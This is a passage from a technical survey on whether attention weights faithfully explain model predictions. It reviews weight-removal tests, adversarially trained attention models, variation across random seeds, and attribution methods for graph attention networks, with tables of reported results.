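The algebra implies that, for a long text, many sets of attention weights produce the same output. The experiment shows that some of these sets are very different from the original weights. A heatmap of the weights therefore doesn't establish that the model needed to attend to the highlighted words.

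It is less clear that the original heatmap is wrong, because a prediction may have several valid explanations, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. In one of their examples, the question is where Sandra is, and the text has one sentence saying that John travelled to the garden and another saying that Sandra did. A model could get "garden" from either sentence, so changing the attention weights need not change the answer.

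### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) made a smaller change. They set one item's weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. They treated the encoded vectors as the inputs, so the attention weights only had to show which vectors mattered to the next step, not which of the original words did.

Serrano and Smith's main models classified documents from four datasets into five or ten classes. These models apply attention to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, but Serrano and Smith altered only the sentence weights. They removed the sentence with the largest weight, and separately a random other sentence, and measured the percentage of test documents whose predicted class changed.

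| Dataset | Average sentences | Only removing the top sentence changes the class | Only removing the random one does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted class about two to five times as often as removing a random one. In the few cases where the random sentence had the larger effect on the output probabilities, the two sentences' weights were usually close. But removing the top sentence left the class unchanged in more than 85% of documents, even though most had only a handful of sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain the same evidence, such as repeated signs that a question is about sports.

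To allow for such repetition, they then removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, either in random order or ranked by attention weight, by gradient, or by the product of the two. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises with the item's attention weight. An order that changes the class with fewer removals is better at finding the items behind the decision.

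Ordering removals by attention often worked better than a random order but clearly worse than ordering them by the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of the two often took slightly fewer removals than ordering by the gradient alone.

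The removal formula helps explain why. Attention gives only an item's weight, the gradient gives information about the item's solo output, and their product uses both.

Attention compares better with the gradient when only the top item is removed. In 14 of the 24 models, which include those without an encoder, removing the item with the largest attention weight changed the predicted class more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. In all 24, removing the item with the largest product of weight and gradient changed the class more often than removing the item with the largest weight. For a very short list, then, attention may be as good as the gradient, but the product is better than attention alone.

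The encoder also made a large difference. In models with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over all the words, the predicted class often changed only after most of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention identified important words about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees better with other importance measures when the encoder does not mix words.

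### Why the task matters

Both of these papers relied heavily on text classification. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared text classification with translation and with tasks that have two input texts, such as answering a question about a passage. They shuffled the attention weights of trained models or made them all equal, and also trained new models with equal weights from the start. The table shows the results for additive attention, with changes in percentage points of accuracy. For translation, the measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

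| Task | Original score | Weights shuffled after training | Weights equal after training | Weights equal during training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 83.4 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −7.8 | −6.3 | −0.5 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
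| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 61.1 | −27.6 | −28.7 | −26.6 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |
| bAbI questions, one fact | 96.1 | −67.8 | −63.4 | −44.4 |
| bAbI questions, three facts | 92.8 | −66.7 | −62.1 | −48.4 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −29.7 | −29.4 | −10.4 |
| Translation (News Commentary) | 12.6 | −12.1 | −11.8 | −8.7 |

Shuffling the weights lowered performance by at most eight points on tasks with a single text but ruined it on the other tasks. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models compute attention scores. With a single text, a word's score depends only on its own encoded vector and on fixed parameters. They compare the resulting weight to a gate, a component that scales a signal up or down, and argue that the weight does not reflect the model's reasoning. With two texts or in translation, the score also depends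 on the other text or on the translation so far.

This argument is not convincing for single texts. A gate that nearly shuts out a word limits that word's influence, so its setting can still be informative. The experiment with more varied vectors is also evidence against the argument, because changing the encoder made shuffling the weights matter even though the attention layer still received only one text. Similar vectors seem to explain the small losses better.

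The large losses on sentence pairs show that the weights carry information the model needs, but not that the word with the largest weight matters most. In the models that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the averaged vectors of one text, and the other text affects the prediction only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal removes that effect, so a model that has to decide whether one sentence follows from another must do so using only one of them. Accuracy on both sets of sentence pairs fell to about a third, which is chance level with three labels.

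In a test closer to that question, the same paper reports what happened when Vashishth and colleagues removed either the most attended input or a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done. The difference in effect was substantial on two-text tasks and translation, but small on single texts, even when the two inputs had considerably different weights. The weights therefore seem to be a better guide to importance when they depend on a query. Results for single-text classifiers do not necessarily apply to transformers, because shuffling the weights in BERT, where every token supplies a query, did substantial damage on single texts too.

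### Removal tests in recent models

Researchers who present a new model with attention now sometimes include a removal test to support their explanations. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, predict which laws apply to a court case. For each predicted law, the explanation consists of the sentence with the largest weight in each of the model's three attention heads. The model encodes each sentence separately and ignores sentence order, so deleting a sentence has the same effect as setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest.

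Deleting the chosen sentences made the model drop the predicted law in 43.0% of predictions on Indian cases and 12.2% on European human rights cases. When the model received only those one to three sentences, from cases that average more than fifty, it still predicted the same law in 70.9% of predictions on Indian cases and 90.2% on European ones. But Pawar and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sentences. They suspect that the European cases are repetitive, and if so, other sentences might also have been enough for the model to predict the same law.

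In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) ran a removal test on a model that forecasts medical measurements. CVTA takes the latest value of each variable, such as heart rate or blood sodium, its recent slope, and the time since it was measured, and uses attention across variables to predict the next values. For each prediction on data from intensive care patients, Joshi and Hauskrecht removed the three variables with the largest weights and rescaled the remaining weights. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 (95% interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). Removing the three variables with the smallest weights changed the error by about −0.00001.

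The most attended variables as a group clearly affect the forecasts. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are "indeed faithful", but the comparison with the least attended variables is too easy, because removing an input whose weight is almost zero changes almost nothing, whatever the input contains. Three random variables, or the three with the largest gradients, would have been a better comparison. The test also does not check whether the top three variables are in the right order, or whether a variable with a middling weight matters more than one of them. The interval is narrow because it comes from many predictions by one trained model on one dataset, so it does not indicate how much the result would vary between training runs.

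These weights are also limited in what they could explain, because CVTA doesn't use the measured values to compute them. It uses only the identity of the variables, the time since each measurement, and whether a measurement exists. Joshi and Hauskrecht describe a patient with dangerously high lactate, for whom the model gave bicarbonate the largest weight, and find this medically plausible. But a healthy patient whose variables were measured at the same times would get the same weights.

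### Weights the model never met in training

The main objection to all these experiments is that altering the weights can put a model in a state that never occurred in training. Its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

When altered attention weights leave the output unchanged, defenders of attention can object that the model would never have computed those weights. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter pressed this objection and trained whole new models instead. The objection weakens the claim that the alternative weights explain the prediction equally well, but the classifier still gave the same answer without the original weights.

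When altering the weights changes the output, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be handling unfamiliar vectors badly. The second explanation seems to account for most of the CVTA result. The model's forecast is a variable's last value plus corrections from attention. Its normal error is 0.00226, and always repeating the last value gives an error of 0.00273. If removing the top three variables had only taken away information, the error should not have risen far above 0.00273. It rose to about 0.044, sixteen times that figure, so the corrections must have become badly wrong.

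Rescaling probably contributed, because it can greatly enlarge contributions that were small in the original model. In one creatinine forecast, the top three variables held 91% of the attention, so removing them would multiply all the other weights by about eleven. Serrano and Smith still had a good reason to rescale the weights, since the average would otherwise shrink towards zero, unlike the averages the classifier was trained on.

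The experiments by Vashishth and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the problem. On the IMDB reviews, switching a trained model to equal weights lowered its score by 6.3 points, but a model trained with equal weights scored only 0.8 points below the original. Most of the original loss therefore came from the sudden change. On the CNN questions, training with equal weights recovered 25 of the 56 lost points, and on SNLI it recovered almost nothing. A retrained model can also learn to solve the task differently, so these differences don't measure the effect of unfamiliar weights alone.

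The same problem affects tests that hide parts of the input. In an experiment on image classifiers, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that, at first, hiding random pixels reduced performance faster than hiding the pixels that explanation methods rated important. The random pixels were presumably less informative, but hiding them left scattered gaps that made the images look stranger.

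One remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that such inputs become familiar. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) hides a random share of the words in each training text, from none to all of them. It then uses a statistical check to see whether the model's internal vectors for the test texts look unusual. The check can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar.

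*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared ordinary models with models also trained on texts with missing words. The extra training lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on six datasets. On film review sentences, removing the words that LIME rated important lowered the score for the predicted class by 52.4 points in the ordinary model and 45.8 points in the model with the extra training. Part of the drop in the ordinary model thus seems to come from its unfamiliarity with missing words, but most of the drop remained after the extra training.

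A similar remedy would be to set random attention weights to zero during training and rescale the rest, so that the model has already been trained with the kind of change made in later removal tests. The results would then apply to the model trained this way, so anyone relying on them would also need to use that model for predictions.

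## Retraining models to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text and inserted them into a trained model. In their 2019 reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no attention layer had computed those weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the classifier, so each part depends on the others. Replacing the weights by hand breaks this dependence, which was the reason for reading the weights as an explanation. Showing that a model could have attended elsewhere requires training one that does, with a single set of parameters for all texts.

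Their other objection was that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. With a long text and only two classes, a search is bound to find other weights that give the same output. They did find the low correlations between attention and other importance measures convincing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets, using the same kind of model, a BiLSTM with additive attention. They measured performance by the F1 score for the positive class, which is high only if the model finds most of the positive texts and mislabels few negative texts as positive.

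### Equal weights as a baseline

If a model does just as well without learned attention, there is little point in asking whether its attention explains its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second version of each model that gave every word the same weight.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Hospital records, anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
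| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention made almost no difference on SST and the two datasets of news and sports posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the latter two, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace's altered weights had little effect on the two dropped datasets, but that is not evidence against attention as an explanation if the tasks never required attention.

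This baseline tests whether the task requires learned attention, but a trained model can depend on attention that its task does not require. Vashishth and colleagues found that on the IMDB reviews, switching a trained model to equal weights hurt performance far more than training with equal weights from the start. Someone who already uses a model with learned attention therefore still has reason to ask what that attention means. On the news articles, both changes barely hurt performance, so there is no point in asking that question there.

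Zhang and von Delft ran a similar check on their classifier of electron arrangements. They replaced learned attention with a fixed pattern that depended only on the distance between grid sites, and the models consistently did worse. Learned attention therefore helped with that task, but the comparison does not show which sites mattered to a prediction.

### Variation between random seeds

A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it.

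The weights stayed surprisingly similar from seed to seed on SST but varied widely on the records of patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace had found that very different weights could give the same output for such records, which is less striking if ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot. But weights that change this much with the seed are a poor guide to what marks a record as non-diabetic.

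Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied the same problem with ten seeds on seven of Jain and Wallace's datasets. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important items differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment models confidently gave the same correct answer while attending to completely different words. Attention was again most stable on SST and least stable on the diabetes records.

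They measured disagreement with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of all listed words that appear on both lists. If the 40 to 60% figures are Jaccard distances, two lists of ten words would share about six to eight words.

Gradient importance and LIME varied between seeds in much the same way, probably because the models themselves differ, in which case two models can have different explanations that are both faithful. A list of highly attended words from one model may then accurately describe that model but not diabetes records in general. A general claim would be better supported if the same words appeared under several seeds. Madhyastha and Jain also reduced the variation by averaging each model's parameters over training, usually with little loss of accuracy.

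Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, suggest why some classes are less stable than others. They trained 200 transformers per dataset with different seeds, kept those of similar accuracy, and compared their explanations on texts where all the models agreed. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the input words, so the study did not test attention weights directly.

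In one dataset of ten-word sentences, every sentence in one class contained the name "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James". The explanations were almost identical across models. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7. The records of patients without diabetes are probably similar, because an explanation that can only highlight words in the text has nothing obvious to highlight in them.

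*SEAT* (2022) also found ordinary attention unstable across seeds in a recurrent network, and proposed a modified form designed to be more stable. Stability is useful, but it doesn't make an explanation faithful, since equal weights would be perfectly stable without showing which inputs matter. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, the attention map was numerically stable in both test settings but matched the effects of interventions in only one.

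### The weights as a guide for a simpler model

For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and gave them to a simpler model. This model processes each word without access to its neighbours, then averages the results using the weights it was given for that text, in both training and testing. If the largest weights fall on informative words, the simpler model should do well.

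| Dataset | F1, equal weights | F1, weights the simple model learned itself | F1, weights from the BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked best on all four datasets, though the margin on SST was small. With these weights, the simple model even did better than a BiLSTM with equal weights. Selecting the right words seems to matter more on these tasks than processing them in context.

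This is good evidence that the weights contain useful information about individual words, because random or meaningless weights would not have helped a different model. But the test does not show that the BiLSTM relied on the words it attended to. Suppose it classifies a review as negative because of the phrase "I walked out", passes that information to the vectors at every position, and then puts most of its attention on "dull". The weights would be very useful to the simple model, because "dull" is good evidence of a negative review. Yet the BiLSTM might have made the same prediction without that word.

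### A model trained to attend differently

The fourth test answers the objection that nobody had trained a model to produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter started from an ordinary trained model, the base model, and trained a second one to match its predictions while attending to different words. For each text, this adversarial model minimises

loss = TVD(p′, p) − λ · KL(α′ ‖ α), with KL(α′ ‖ α) = Σⱼ α′ⱼ ln(α′ⱼ/αⱼ)

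where p and α are the base model's prediction and attention weights, and p′ and α′ are the adversarial model's. The first term, the total variation distance, measures the change in the prediction. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows when the adversarial model puts weight on words that the base model nearly ignored.

The number λ sets how large a change in the prediction is acceptable in exchange for different attention. Suppose the adversarial model puts almost all its weight on a word to which the base model gave 0.0001. The divergence is then about 9.2. With λ = 0.001, this divergence subtracts 0.0092 from the loss, so the shift in attention lowers the loss overall as long as it changes the predicted probability by less than 0.0092. With λ = 0, the loss depends only on the predictions.

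Wiegreffe and Pinter tried 10 to 16 values of λ per dataset. The table shows the models with the highest F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of at least 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69.

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversarial model | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Average change in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
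| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

A consistently trained model can therefore attend to quite different words and still perform as well as the base model. The scores are slightly inflated because the selection used the test data, but they differ very little from the base models' scores. This result confirms a weaker version of Jain and Wallace's finding and answers the objection that no real model would produce such weights.

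Pushing attention further away affected F1 very differently across datasets. On the diabetes records, a JSD of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. On IMDB, even a JSD of 0.691, practically the maximum, left F1 at 0.885, slightly above the score with equal weights. On SST, attention could move almost anywhere with little loss in F1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against the change in attention. If the curve rises steeply from the start, the model can't attend elsewhere without changing its predictions, which supports reading attention as a faithful explanation. If the curve stays flat at first, attention is easy to manipulate. Most of the curves started flat. The main exception was the data on patients with diabetes, as it had been for Jain and Wallace.

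The curves also showed that searching for separate weights for each text, as Jain and Wallace did, had exaggerated the problem. At a similar change in prediction, their method moved attention much further than any trained model did. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", their method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversarial model spread substantial weight over several words.

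Individual points on these curves are probably noisy. On SST, raising λ by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, raised the average JSD from 0.15 to 0.51. When λ was 0, the new models' attention stayed close to the base model's (JSD between 0.04 and 0.10), even though nothing in the loss rewarded this. This suggests that training towards the same predictions tends to produce similar attention weights, unless the similarity came from shared starting values.

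### Why the adversarial weights were poor guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the adversarial weights to the simple model from the third test. They used λ = 0.001, which changed attention more than in the table above. F1 was 0.503 on diabetes, 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDB, far below the scores with the base model's weights. Even equal weights did much better on SST and IMDB. The adversarial weights matched the base model's weights only on anemia, where F1 was 0.932, perhaps because they had changed less there.

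They take this as evidence that the adversarial weights are not an equally good alternative, which is right if "good" means carrying useful information. But the result partly follows from how they trained the adversarial model. The third test had already shown that the base model attends to informative words, and the loss rewards weight on words that the base model ignored. Training therefore shifts weight away from informative words, whereas equal weights leave some on them.

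The adversarial BiLSTM can still classify the reviews because its encoder mixes information across words. Its vector for "and" may contain information about "brilliant" and "moving", so attending to "and" is enough. The simple model receives the same weight but only the word "and" itself, which carries almost no information about sentiment. The simple model's failure therefore does not show that attention is less faithful in the adversarial model than in the base model.

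Other researchers have since trained models whose attention misrepresents which inputs they rely on. High accuracy and sensible-looking weights are therefore not enough to establish that attention is faithful, especially if the person who trained the model had a reason to hide something.

In a talk on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter summarized their tests as three requirements for faithful attention: it should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful out of context. Attention comes closest to meeting all three on the diabetes task, at least for patients who have the disease. On SST, it clearly fails the second and barely meets the other two. They concluded that whether attention is faithful depends heavily on the task.

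### An explanation or the explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that the words "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same negative prediction. They acknowledged that a prediction may have several valid explanations, but held that the model should then highlight all of them. They accepted that a sufficient but not exhaustive explanation may be fine in some settings and "problematic in others".

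Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind some tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions must be unfaithful. The assumption seems too strong. If a review contains two damning sentences, one model might rely on the first and another on the second, and a faithful method should explain them differently. The adversarial models are therefore weaker evidence against attention than they appear. Experiments that change the attention weights in one fixed model avoid this difficulty, but they still have the problem of unfamiliar weights.

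Still, calling attention weights "an explanation" only addresses the objection that other explanations are possible. It provides no evidence that the highlighted words influenced the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the existence of alternatives should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

An explanation doesn't have to be unique when someone needs only one reason that they can check. Pawar and colleagues, who predict which laws apply to a court case, explicitly rely on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument. A lawyer can read the highlighted sentences and discard a predicted law if they don't support it. It does little harm if other sentences in the case would have supported the same law. In the European cases, the highlighted sentences were usually sufficient for the prediction but rarely necessary.

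In another of Pawar and colleagues' examples, the same lawyer might ask why a particular law does not apply. Highlighting one sufficient passage cannot answer that, because the answer depends on what is missing from the whole case.

Audits for discrimination also need more than one sufficient explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a system that recommends whether to release a prisoner on bail and bases its decision on the words "white" or "black". A faithful explanation that highlights one of these words reveals a problem, even if other explanations exist. But one that highlights a previous conviction does not rule out discrimination, because race might have produced the same recommendation in another way. An auditor would have to change the references to race and see whether the recommendation changes. A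 prisoner who wants to know what would have led to a different decision needs the same kind of test.

Recent authors still disagree about how much to conclude from attention. Zhang and von Delft write that there is a consensus that attention maps provide "at least *an* (if not *the*) explanation" of a model's inner workings, and they use the maps to interpret their network as a process that spreads information across the grid. That use is reasonable because it concerns the form of the computation more than the importance of any one site. Their training runs varied a lot, and only about one in seven produced a top-performing model, so a claim about particular sites would need a comparison across runs.

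There is no such consensus about faithfulness. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Kadem and Zheng argue that looking at attention weights without intervening in the model cannot establish what caused an output. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* also calls for an intervention before reading a heatmap as an explanation.

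The choice of intervention also matters, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The more useful measure for the lawyer is whether the highlighted sentences are enough to produce the prediction, and for the bail audit it is whether changing the references to race changes the recommendation.

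## Graphs in which the right answer is known

Researchers build artificial graphs in which they decide which edges determine each label. They can then check whether a trained network's attention picks out these ground-truth edges. They can't do this with film reviews, because nobody can say for certain which words make a review negative.

BA-Shapes is a common example. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* describes it as a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached at random places and some extra random edges. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one, and the edges of the house are the ground truth. In another artificial graph, Infection, a few nodes are infected, and every other node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The ground truth is the path between the node and that infected node.

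### Right label, different route

The ground-truth edges determine the label, but a network may predict the label some other way. A faithful explanation of that network would then disagree with the ground truth. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore argues against using ground truth to judge explanations of such networks.

Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B. A network can learn to detect only B and predict "A" whenever B is missing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a case like this, in which the network's built-in constants produce the prediction "A". No explanation method can find motif A in such a case, because the network doesn't use it.

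A network can be highly accurate and still have learned a looser rule than its builders intended. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which generates examples of what a network assigns to each class, examined a network that recognised motifs with 99.6% accuracy. The network was very likely to label as House-X each of eight motifs that shared a feature with the House-X motif but belonged to a different class.

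The opposite error is also possible, because some ground truths are easy to match without knowing anything about the network. The house in BA-Shapes surrounds the node being explained, so listing the nearest edges does well. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which compared ten explanation methods on eight types of graph network, also warns about shortcuts in such datasets.

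### Following attention through the layers

A network with several layers gives each edge a weight in every layer, and studies that test attention on graphs have mostly averaged these weights. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin and colleagues argue that averaging does not account for how information reaches the node whose label is being explained. They propose GAtt, a calculation that follows the network's computation tree.

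The target is the root of this tree. Its children are the nodes whose features the last layer averages, which are the target's neighbours and, because of the self-loop, the target itself. The children of each of these are the nodes whose features the previous layer averaged for it, and so on, with one level per layer.

If the target A of a two-layer network has a neighbour B, and B has a neighbour C, the edge from B to A appears twice in the tree. In the first layer it brings B's original features to A, and A's self-loop then carries them through the second layer. In the second layer it brings B's updated features to A. The edge from C to B appears only once, in the first layer. It also has a weight in the second layer, but what it brings to B then can't reach A because there is no third layer.

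GAtt multiplies the weight at each appearance by all the weights on the rest of the path to the root, and adds up the results. For target i, the score of the edge from node k to node j is

score(k → j) = Σₘ Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ αⱼₖ⁽ᵐ⁾

where αⱼₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the edge's attention weight in layer m. Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ covers the later layers: it multiplies the weights along each path from j to i and adds up the products. In the last layer it is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices gives the same result without drawing the tree.

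In the example below, A's self-loop has a second-layer weight of 0.25. The weights for the first edge come from Shin and colleagues.

| Edge | First-layer weight | Second-layer weight | Layer average | GAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475 |
| C to B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |

The average ranks the edge from C to B first, partly because of a second-layer weight that cannot affect A. GAtt ranks the edge from B to A first.

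Each layer adds a total of 1 to a target's GAtt scores, counting self-loops, so in a two-layer network at least half of the total goes to edges that lead directly into the target, whatever the network has learned. GAtt still uses only the attention weights, not the length or direction of the vectors they multiply, so it can't show whether an edge supports or opposes the prediction.

### GAtt on real graphs

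Real graphs come with no record of which edges matter to a prediction, so Shin and colleagues tested faithfulness by intervention. They chose 100 target nodes in each of seven graphs, which were four citation networks and three collections of university web pages. For each edge that could affect a target, they set the attention score to zero before softmax and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class dropped. The table shows the correlation between this drop and the edge's attribution in two-layer networks with one attention head.

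| Graph | GAT, GAtt | GAT, layer average | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

GAtt predicts the effect of an edge far better than the layer average does for the original GAT, but both methods correlate only weakly with that effect for GATv2. On Cora, GAtt's Kendall's tau, a measure that compares only the order of the edges, was 0.71 with GAT and 0.11 with GATv2. On Pubmed with GATv2, it was slightly negative.

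Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to GAT's static attention, which makes its weights more predictable. The test itself may also suit GAT better. Setting an edge's score to zero does not make its weight zero, and if the score was negative, the weight increases. This increase is usually small in GAT, which shrinks negative scores to a fifth of their size, but it can be larger in GATv2, which can produce strongly negative scores.

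GAtt did better at predicting whether the predicted class would change at all. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random edge that changes the class has a higher attribution than a random edge that does not. In the two-layer networks, GAtt scored between 0.87 and 0.99 with GAT and between 0.73 and nearly 1 with GATv2. Random attributions should score about 0.5, but they scored 0.13 on Pubmed with GATv2, so very few edges can have changed the class there, and the figures for that graph are unreliable.

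To find out where the improvement came from, Shin and colleagues also added up an edge's weights wherever it appears in the tree, without multiplying them by the later weights. In two-layer GATs, this sum gave correlations of 0.77 on Cora and Pubmed and 0.81 on Citeseer. Most of the gain over the layer average therefore came from counting an edge only where it can reach the target. Multiplying by the later weights mattered more in three-layer networks, where it raised the correlation on Pubmed from 0.42 to 0.85.

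These experiments omit a useful baseline, the GAtt formula with every attention weight replaced by an equal share. That version would depend only on the shape of the graph and would resemble personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from the target visits them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* lists personalised PageRank among the trivial explanations that can pass such tests. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of GAtt's success comes from the learned weights.

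The main results also come from networks with a single head. When Shin and colleagues averaged eight heads before applying GAtt to a three-layer GAT, the correlation on Pubmed fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The correlation fell much less for the two-layer network.

### GAtt on graphs with known answers

Shin and colleagues measured how well each method separates ground-truth edges from the others on BA-Shapes and Infection, again by AUROC. The comparison includes PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to predict the important edges, and FastDnX, which trains a simpler network to imitate the original and then explains the imitation. All the networks they set out to explain had three layers.

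| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Layer average | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Gradient | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |
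| Random | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

GAtt beat the layer average in every case and was the best method on Infection. On BA-Shapes, FastDnX did better and the plain gradient did about as well. But FastDnX was close to random on Infection with GATv2, so a high score on BA-Shapes is weak evidence that a method will do well elsewhere. GAtt's score on BA-Shapes may be partly due to the edges' closeness to the target, since GAtt strongly favoured the nearest edges even within a house.

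Attention can differ from the ground truth and still be faithful to how a network makes its predictions. Of the two networks trained on Infection, GATv2 labelled 99.9% of the test nodes correctly and GAT only 92.7%, yet attention matched the true path better in GAT. Either GATv2 relied partly on other edges, or it relied on the path and its attention did not reflect this. Knowing the true path is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

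A network also has good reason to use edges outside the path. To establish that a node is two steps from the nearest infected node, it has to rule out infection in every direct neighbour. The edges to those neighbours therefore all matter, although the ground truth includes only the edges on the path.

Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" with the right calculation. That fairly describes their results for the original GAT with one head, but their results for GATv2 are too weak to support it.

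### The right node and the size of its weight

*Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller test, intended as a simple model of traffic. A central node stands for a vehicle and two outer nodes for other road users. Each node has one random number as its feature. Exactly one outer node is relevant, and a one-layer network has to output the difference between that node's number and the central node's.

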